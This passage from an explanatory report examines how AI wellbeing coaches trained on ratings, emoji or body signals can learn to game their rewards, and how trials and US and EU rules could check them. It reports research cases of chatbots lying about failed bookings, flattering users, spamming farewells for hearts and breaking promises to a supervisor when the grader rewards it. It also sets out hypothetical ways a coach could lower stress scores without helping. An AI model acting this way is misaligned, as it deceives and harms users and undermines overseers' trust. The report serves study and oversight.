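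Harm this selective is hard to find. If 2% of users always get harmful advice, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The 2% model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

#### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

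The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter caught less easily. For example, it raised doubts about the weather.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always described harmful advice as good for the user. An AI coach's claim to be acting for a user's wellbeing is therefore weak evidence that it is.

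The main limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The experiment shows what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how common they are. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful, so the result does not depend on one small model.

### Hearts and farewells

Meta has run a similar experiment on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They then trained chatbots using separate rewards for the predicted chance of a heart, helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

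| | No reward for hearts | Moderate reward | Strong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot learned to end conversations. In the worst cases it said goodbye over and over. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, where a user said the day was going badly, the ordinary reply ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the reply predicted to be more likely to get a heart ended with encouragement and a list of resources.

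The farewells explain little of the gain in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that also held in the live test, the extra farewells produced about 7% of the 28% increase. A more cheerful tone probably accounts for much of the rest. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, areas where a wellbeing coach would also work.

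Helpfulness fell 16% in the version that earned the most hearts, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' description of their method as maintaining helpfulness. They report visible gaming only in that version, but the moderate version had already made most of the shift towards farewells. It looked healthier mainly because it didn't repeat them.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

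The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI does not quantify how much each change contributed. The episode is therefore good evidence that training of this kind can go wrong, but weaker evidence that the ratings reward caused the sycophancy.

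OpenAI's checks did not catch the update's sycophancy before release. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to check the result. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

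#### What users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same tension in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Software flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones got more approval than average.

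Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's judgment or wording, often because they said they regretted doing so. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only when users notice it. This evidence is observational, so it doesn't show how the same users would have rated a better reply.

Training on preferences does not necessarily make models manipulative. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more replies did not much change how often the selected reply was harmful.

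### Models that follow the grader

The models so far could have learned these behaviors without representing the reward. Messages with "bye" earned hearts, so training made "bye" more common. A more capable model might infer what its grader rewards and aim for that directly.

A model that pursues the grader's approval is hard to detect because it behaves just like one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite information about what the grader and the developer want. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.

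Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compares versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
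|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what the grader rewarded. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In tests of coding style, the shift towards what the grader rewarded was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, which were mostly coding, and note that a model may behave differently in ordinary chat. Released models also get safety training. But if a wellbeing coach learned to follow its grader, it could infer that the watch's stress score decides its reward and choose whatever lowers that score, without first having to discover a trick by chance. It would also do well on any wellbeing test that it recognized as a test.

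### A coach rewarded for lowering stress

A hypothetical language-model coach reads its user's stress score from a watch. The user is anxious about a tax bill. The coach can help the user write to the tax office, suggest a film, or advise leaving the bill unopened. The numbers below are invented.

| Reply | Fall in stress score that evening | Change in wellbeing a month later | Sum, counted equally | Sum, with wellbeing counted twice |
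|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the letter | 2 | +3 | 5 | 8 |
| Suggest a film | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave it unopened | 8 | −2 | 6 | 4 |

If the coach is rewarded for lowering the user's stress score, it learns to recommend leaving the envelope unopened, the only reply that makes the user worse off. Writing to the tax office is stressful, so recommending it earns less reward. The coach can learn this without any knowledge of tax or intent to harm.

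Now suppose the company also asks about wellbeing a month later. Let S be the fall in the stress score, W the later change in wellbeing, and λ the weight on wellbeing:

$$R = S + \lambda W.$$

Helping scores higher than the film when 2 + 3λ > 6, or λ > 4/3. It scores higher than avoidance when 2 + 3λ > 8 − 2λ, or λ > 6/5. The coach therefore helps only if λ is above 4/3. With equal weights (λ = 1), avoidance and the film tie for first place, so the delayed measure has not fixed the problem.

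Missing answers make this worse. If only half the users answer a month later and the software counts each missing answer as zero, a weight of 2 works like a weight of 1. The company would think it had put wellbeing first, but the coach would go back to advising users to watch films and leave envelopes unopened. Rewarding only the later measure would select the right reply in this example, but feedback on each reply would take a month to arrive.

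#### Evidence for waiting

Delayed feedback has worked in a simpler setting. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on ratings from a simulated customer. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they chose had the resolution they needed. Then 200 people each tried one version.

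| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good. The first had learned to raise false hopes, for instance by claiming that products had features they lacked.

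Wellbeing is harder to judge than a television's resolution, which a customer can check in seconds, because someone's mood next month also depends on their job, health and family. Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes instead of waiting for them, but a simulation of someone's life could easily be wrong.

### Four ways to lower the score without helping

The coach's advice to ignore the bill is one of at least four ways a learning system could improve a body signal without improving the person's life. Researchers have seen versions of all four in language models trained on ratings or emoji, but it is an inference that systems trained on body signals would use them too.

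| Method | What the coach might do | What researchers have observed | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Agree with and praise the user | The GPT-4o update flattered and validated real users | That a coach would learn this from a stress score |
| Avoidance | Steer the user away from useful but stressful tasks | A model discouraged simulated users from making bookings that would fail | That stress readings would teach the same habit |
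| Choosing when to measure | Intervene just before stress would fall anyway | Meta's chatbot moved towards farewells, when people tend to give hearts | That a coach would learn the timing of body signals |
| Shaping expectations | Tell users that they are already calmer | A shopping chatbot learned to raise false hopes | That the user's belief would change the sensor reading |

Soothing can be legitimate, since someone having a panic attack may need to calm down before anything else can help. It becomes gaming when a calmer reading replaces help the person needed. *Position* (2026), an argument for training models on wellbeing, warns that models rewarded for affirmation fail to distinguish supporting people from endorsing their beliefs. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context makes models more sycophantic. A coach that detects distress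 might therefore agree more readily with distressed users at a time when they especially need a second opinion.

A system needs the least influence over the user when it earns reward by timing its advice. Heart rate tends to fall by itself after a peak, so a learning system that is rewarded for lowering it and chooses when to give advice could earn a large reward by giving useless advice at the peaks.

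### Believing in the AI

Shaping expectations could work even if the coach does nothing else, because people expect AI to help them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments in which 369 and 100 people solved word puzzles. Some thought an AI was adapting the puzzles to them, but no AI was involved and the difficulty was the same for everyone. Those who thought an AI was helping expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had.

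People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles. This doesn't show that higher expectations improved their performance, since people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect a high score. The evidence for the effect on expectations is stronger.

Warning users about an AI may not remove its placebo effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants expected a sham AI to improve their performance even when the researchers had described it negatively. The paper also cites earlier work in which a sham AI changed people's decision-making and physiology. If so, belief can change sensor readings as well as questionnaire answers, and a fall in a user's heart rate would not prove that an AI coach's advice was good. These were short laboratory tasks, though, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts over months of use.

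### Do people come to rely on chatbots?

An AI coach that makes people feel better in the short term might also make them more dependent on it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, and that sycophantic replies increased users' trust in the AI and reliance on it. This gives users a reason to return to a model that flatters them, which leaves developers with little incentive to make it less sycophantic.

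Longer randomized trials have had less alarming results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) describes a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have a particular type of conversation. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent.

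The trial's most worrying result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it more. The preregistered questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, are about differences between kinds of chatbot and conversation, so the answers can't show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one.

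*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two, which could mean that the chatbot encouraged them to seek company or that it did not satisfy their need for it.

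Ten minutes a day for three weeks may be too little to create dependence, and neither trial used a chatbot that was learning to lower its users' stress. The results are evidence against rapid harm to the average user, but they provide little evidence about a susceptible 2% of users.

### Are body signals harder to flatter?

Some researchers think body signals could be better rewards than ratings. A user may press thumbs-up out of politeness, or rate a whole conversation by how it ended. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* that people give ratings after a conversation, and that these miss how they felt from moment to moment. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) favours a brain response that occurs when someone sees an error, because people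 produce it automatically and can't easily fake it.

Politeness doesn't distort involuntary reactions, but they can still be reactions to the wrong thing. The brain produces an error response only when the person perceives an error, so a user who believes a false booking confirmation would not produce one. The "agreement" signal that Mihić Zidar and colleagues want to detect reflects whether events match what a person expects. A model rewarded for it might learn to tell people what they already think, much like a model rewarded with thumbs-up ratings.

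The technology is also at an early stage. Their pilot had four participants, two for mental workload and two for agreement. The workload decoder produced plausible results in conversation, with a significant trend in one of the two participants. The agreement decoder was correct about 66% of the time on a simple grid task, and the researchers did not evaluate its accuracy in conversation.

Relying on a live person's physical responses could slow a chatbot's gaming of the reward. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a reward model that uses people's mouse and eye movements as they read, so it can't score a new reply until someone has read it. Meta's program predicted heart reactions without a reader, which allowed the chatbot to train against the predictions. The need for a reader would disappear if a company trained a program to predict the body's response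 from the text alone.

Sensors also produce far more data than heart reactions do. At Meta's average rate, someone who sends a chatbot 20 messages a day reacts with a heart about once every 50 days. A watch that calculates stress every three minutes can supply up to 480 scores a day. A system can learn what changes those scores long before it receives any answer about the user's wellbeing a month later.

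Involuntary feedback also removes a safeguard. A user who realizes that the coach is flattering them can press thumbs-down even if the flattery felt good, but they can't deliberately signal disapproval through their heart rate.

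## How to test an AI wellbeing system, and what the rules require

An AI coach that learns to lower its user's stress score may also learn to win the user's approval, so neither the score nor the approval can show whether it helps. To find out, a company would need to run a sham-controlled trial like those used for neurofeedback, adapted to software that learns.

A hypothetical app reads a stress score from a watch every three minutes. A few times a day it suggests one of 20 exercises, such as slow breathing, a walk or writing down a worry, and a language model answers whatever the user writes back. The app records how far the score falls over the next half hour and uses the results to choose which exercises to suggest next and when.

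Researchers recruit adults with moderate distress and have them wear the watch without the coach for two weeks, to allow for some regression to the mean. They then randomly assign everyone to one of four groups for 12 weeks, and afterwards switch the coach off for four weeks.

### What the four groups show

| Group | What people get | Fall in distress, in points (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Real coach | Exercises the app chooses using their own stress score | 7 |
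| Sham coach | Exercises the app chose for another person, using that person's score | 6 |
| Random order | The same exercises just as often, in random order and at random times | 5 |
| Usual care | The watch, and whatever help they would normally seek | 2 |

The difference between the real and sham coaches, 1 point in this example, is the effect of using this user's body signal. If the real coach lowers the stress score more than the sham does but doesn't reduce distress any further, it is optimizing the score rather than the user's wellbeing.

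The sham coach can still beat random order, because some of what it learned from another person applies to most people. Perhaps exercises work better in the evening, or walks help more than writing. In the invented results this adds 1 point, which a company could achieve using a fixed timetable and no sensor. The 3 points between random order and usual care come from the exercises themselves, the conversation, and people's hopes, and people would have improved by the remaining 2 points anyway.

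These groups don't separate the effect of the sensor from the effect of the learning. A simple rule that suggested slow breathing whenever the user's own score passed 75 might do as well as the learning system, and testing that would require a fifth group.

### A sham that has to adapt

Neurofeedback researchers can replay another person's session as a sham treatment because feedback such as a growing circle looks much the same to everyone. A replayed conversation would mention details of someone else's life, such as a call with a sister the user doesn't have, and the user would notice. The sham coach therefore has to talk to its user live, without using the user's body signal.

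A sham coach used as a control would learn only from noise if it were fed another person's stress score, because its suggestions can't affect that person's heart. By week six, the real coach might have settled on suggesting walks, while the sham coach still switched between walks and writing from week to week. Users might notice, and outperforming such an erratic coach would prove little.

It would be better to borrow the app's decisions from another person, as well as the signal behind them. Before the trial, the researchers run the real coach with about 100 donors and record which exercises it chose and when. Each sham user then gets one donor's sequence, and the language model words every suggestion to fit the sham user's conversation. Like the real coach, the sham coach comes to repeat some exercises more than others, but these are the exercises the real coach favoured for the donor.

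Users could still detect the sham in other ways, and those who suspect it may try less hard. A user whose watch shows a stress score of just 15 will doubt a coach that has just offered help with tension, so the app has to hide the score from every group and never mention it. A prompt during a run would also raise suspicion, so all the coached groups should use the wearer's own motion sensor to delay prompts, much as the largest ADHD trial added each child's own artefacts to the sham signal.

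Someone who writes "awful day" has told the language model about their stress without any sensor. Both versions should receive the text, so that the trial measures what the sensor adds to an ordinary conversation. Each user also needs a separate copy of the learning software. Otherwise, what the software learns from the real group would affect how it treats the others.

### An outcome the coach never sees

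The main outcome is a questionnaire about distress and daily functioning at week 12. A university team collects the answers through a separate website and keeps them from the company until the trial ends. If the company used the answers to choose between versions of the coach, the questionnaire would become another proxy.

People know what they have experienced when they rate their own distress, but trained interviewers who don't know which group they are in can also rate it by phone. *Consensus on the Reporting and Experimental Design of clinical and cognitive-behavioural Neurofeedback* gives a good example from a school trial, in which observers who didn't know the pupils' groups recorded their behaviour in class, and the pupils didn't know they were being observed. The comparison with usual care will still be weaker, because participants receiving usual care know they have no coach.

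After the first week and again at the end, the team should ask coached participants whether they think the coach used their own readings. Early guesses can reveal a leak before many people have improved. By the end, people may be guessing from how they feel, as may have happened in the HIRREM insomnia trial. The questions should let people say they don't know. In an ADHD pilot that the same article quotes, 24% of parents guessed correctly, 47% guessed wrongly and 29% declined to guess.

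Researchers should record movement, loose straps, illness, alcohol and hours without the watch, and compare these between groups. Otherwise, a coach that gets people to sit down before a reading could look like one that calms them. In a brain-scanner study quoted in the article, people's apparent control of the signal correlated at −0.45 with changes in their breathing.

#### Harms and the weeks without the coach

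All four groups should answer the same questions about harm, including worse sleep or anxiety, missed appointments, unpaid bills, and treatment they stopped or put off. An average can hide harm to a few people. If the coach made 2% of users worse by one standard deviation, the group average would move by only 0.02, but about seven people in a group of 356 would have been harmed. An independent clinician should read the conversations of everyone who gets much worse. Even if none of the 356 came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

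At week 16, after four weeks without the coach, everyone answers the questionnaire again. This serves the same purpose as Bose's transfer test, but with control groups. If the real coach's advantage over the sham has disappeared, users may have needed the coach to maintain the benefit, or the benefit may have faded even with it. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by letting a random half of the real-coach group keep the coach for those four weeks.

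### What carries over from the neurofeedback checklist

Most of these precautions come from the CRED-nf checklist, which the consensus article sets out. More than 80 researchers signed the article, including Lubar, who developed theta/beta training, and Thibault, one of neurofeedback's best-known critics. Fifteen of the checklist's 23 items are essential in every study, and registering the plan in advance is also essential for clinical trials.

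| Checklist item | What an AI coach trial should report |
|---|---|
| How the software extracts the signal (4a) | How the watch calculates the stress score |
| When trainees get rewards, and why (4b) | What the app's own reward is |
| Hardware and software versions (4e) | Every update, and what the app has learned at each stage |
| Strategies participants used (3c) | Exercises the app came to favour, and which ones people did |
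| Success in changing the signal (5a) | Whether the score fell more than with the sham |
| Direct comparison of the groups (5c) | The same |
| A meaningful improvement, defined in advance (6a) | The same, with harms |

The checklist assumes that the person learns while the feedback rule stays fixed. It therefore has no item on whether the system has access to the outcome used to judge it, which matters most for a coach that learns. The checklist also only encourages researchers to blind raters, check whether people guessed their group, and test people without feedback, but all three should be essential for a coach.

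Many studies don't meet even the essential items. *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback*, a review of training that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain, found that studies met on average 63% of the essential items and 10% of the encouraged ones. In the trauma trials that Berman and colleagues reviewed, the three largest effects came from the studies that followed the checklist least. Those studies also compared neurofeedback with passive controls such as waiting lists, which probably explains much of the difference in effect size. Completing the checklist doesn't make a trial good, because a study can fully report poor choices.

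### How many people the trial needs

Item 1b of the checklist requires researchers to justify their sample size, ideally based on the smallest effect that would matter. The checklist advises against relying on effects reported in earlier papers, because journals tend to publish the larger ones.

Let d be the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

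$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. The 1.96 sets the 5% level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| Effect (d) | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 | 252 |
| 0.21 (standard neurofeedback protocols for ADHD) | 356 | 1,424 |
| 0.16 (headbands and distress) | 613 | 2,452 |

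The headband studies that Treves and colleagues reviewed usually had 30 to 50 participants. Even with 50, a trial has only about a 9% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16. The effect would have to be about 0.8 for the chance to reach 80%.

Even a carefully planned trial can be too small if its planners overestimate the effect. The German ADHD trial with shoulder-muscle feedback had a target of 72 children per group, which would give it a 90% chance of detecting the 0.55 difference its planners expected based on a pilot. If the true effect was 0.21, the chance of detecting it was about 25%.

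If a fifth of participants drop out, a trial that needs 356 people per group must recruit 445. Measuring distress at the start and adjusting for it reduces the number needed. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, the reduction is 36%, from 356 to 228 per group. A start-up may still struggle to recruit that many people, but a company with a million users should be able to.

### What sellers must show in the United States

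An American company could sell this coach without running such a trial. In 2016, Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a medical device, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. *General Wellness*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on January 6, 2026, to replace its 2019 guidance, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. The FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products, including watches, are medical devices or meet the rules for them. The guidance isn't binding, and ordinary laws against false advertising still apply.

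Whether a seller can make a claim depends heavily on its wording, even when the software is the same. A seller can claim that a product helps people manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. It can also claim that tracking sleep, work and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety".

According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the FDA's new guidance expressly covers wearables that estimate measures such as heart rate variability. These wearables can relate their readings to stress or recovery, but must not guide medical treatment. If a reading mimics one that doctors use, the company must validate it. The company's own testing can be enough, but this validation doesn't cover the coach's advice.

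An app can suggest that a user see a professional about an unusual reading, but it can't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns that parts of the policy may be hard to apply. For example, an AI coach's advice to rest may be lifestyle advice for one user but interfere with another's treatment for anxiety.

The FDA's test for low risk mostly covers physical hazards. It excludes implants, products that pierce the skin, lasers, and electrical stimulation to improve memory. These exclusions don't cover harmful advice, such as telling a user to leave a tax bill unopened. The guidance also states that inclusion in the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective, so buyers shouldn't treat it as an endorsement.

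### What EU law forbids

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a wellness company to prove that its product improves wellbeing either, but it bans some uses. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

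#### Manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies if the system materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

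The first ban covers a system that has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that wasn't its objective, so a company can't rely only on the defence that it didn't plan the distortion. But the ban also requires significant harm, which is a high threshold. A sleep score that is ten points too high probably wouldn't meet it, while a coach that encourages a gambler to steal medication could well do so. The second ban's list doesn't include gullibility, which the chatbot in Williams's experiment learned to exploit.

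#### Stress monitoring at work and school

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published on February 4, 2025, interpret the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, including heartbeats and EEG. They are not binding, but they are unusually specific about stress.

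An employer can't monitor staff stress in general or use AI to detect burnout, even to protect their health. It can monitor stress where a lapse would be dangerous, such as around hazardous machines or chemicals, but can't reuse the data to judge performance. A student can buy an AI coach that reads emotions from heart data, but a university can't require students to use it.

The ban has some odd gaps. It doesn't cover a system that infers an employee's mood only from the content of written messages, because text isn't biometric data. It also doesn't cover detecting fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state. A company could therefore try to sell employers much the same heart data as a "recovery" score.

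Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that high-risk deadlines moved to 2027 and 2028, and for emotion recognition the new date is December 2, 2027. Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) notes that the core transparency rules, which include the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, kept their start date of August 2, 2026. Whether a consumer watch's stress score counts as emotion recognition is less clear, and companies will probably argue that it describes the body rather than an emotion.

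### How strict should the rules be?

*FDA General Wellness Policy for Wearables* (Chen, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new policy as a way for the agency to "get out of the way". There is a reasonable case for that. A breathing app is about as dangerous as a book on meditation, which nobody has to test in a trial before publishing. Requiring a trial with 1,424 people could stop a small company from launching a harmless product. Relief also helps users even if it comes from expectation. The European Union explained its delay on more practical grounds, saying that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance harder than expected.

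Bose argues for stricter rules because current ones provide no way to detect a device that raises its own score without helping anyone. Bose would require a preregistered test without the device before a company can claim any benefit. The headband studies' poor record of checking for harm supports this. Sellers also have little reason to pay for a trial that might show their sensor is useless. The AI Act cites the "limited reliability" of emotion recognition as a reason for caution.

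The light approach suits products that play music or time a breath. It is much less suited to coaches that learn, because they can change after sale and their main risk is bad advice. Bose's test would also let through some products that work only as placebos, since a placebo effect can outlast the device. A fairer rule would tie the evidence to the claim. A company that charges for advice based on the user's own body should have to show that this advice works better than advice based on someone else's body.

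A single trial before launch would soon be out of date for software that keeps learning. A large company could instead ask users to consent to a small chance of getting the exercises in random order, and keep 1% of them in that group, which would be 10,000 people out of a million users. Even if one in ten users answered a wellbeing questionnaire, the company could detect a difference between the groups of about 0.09 standard deviations.
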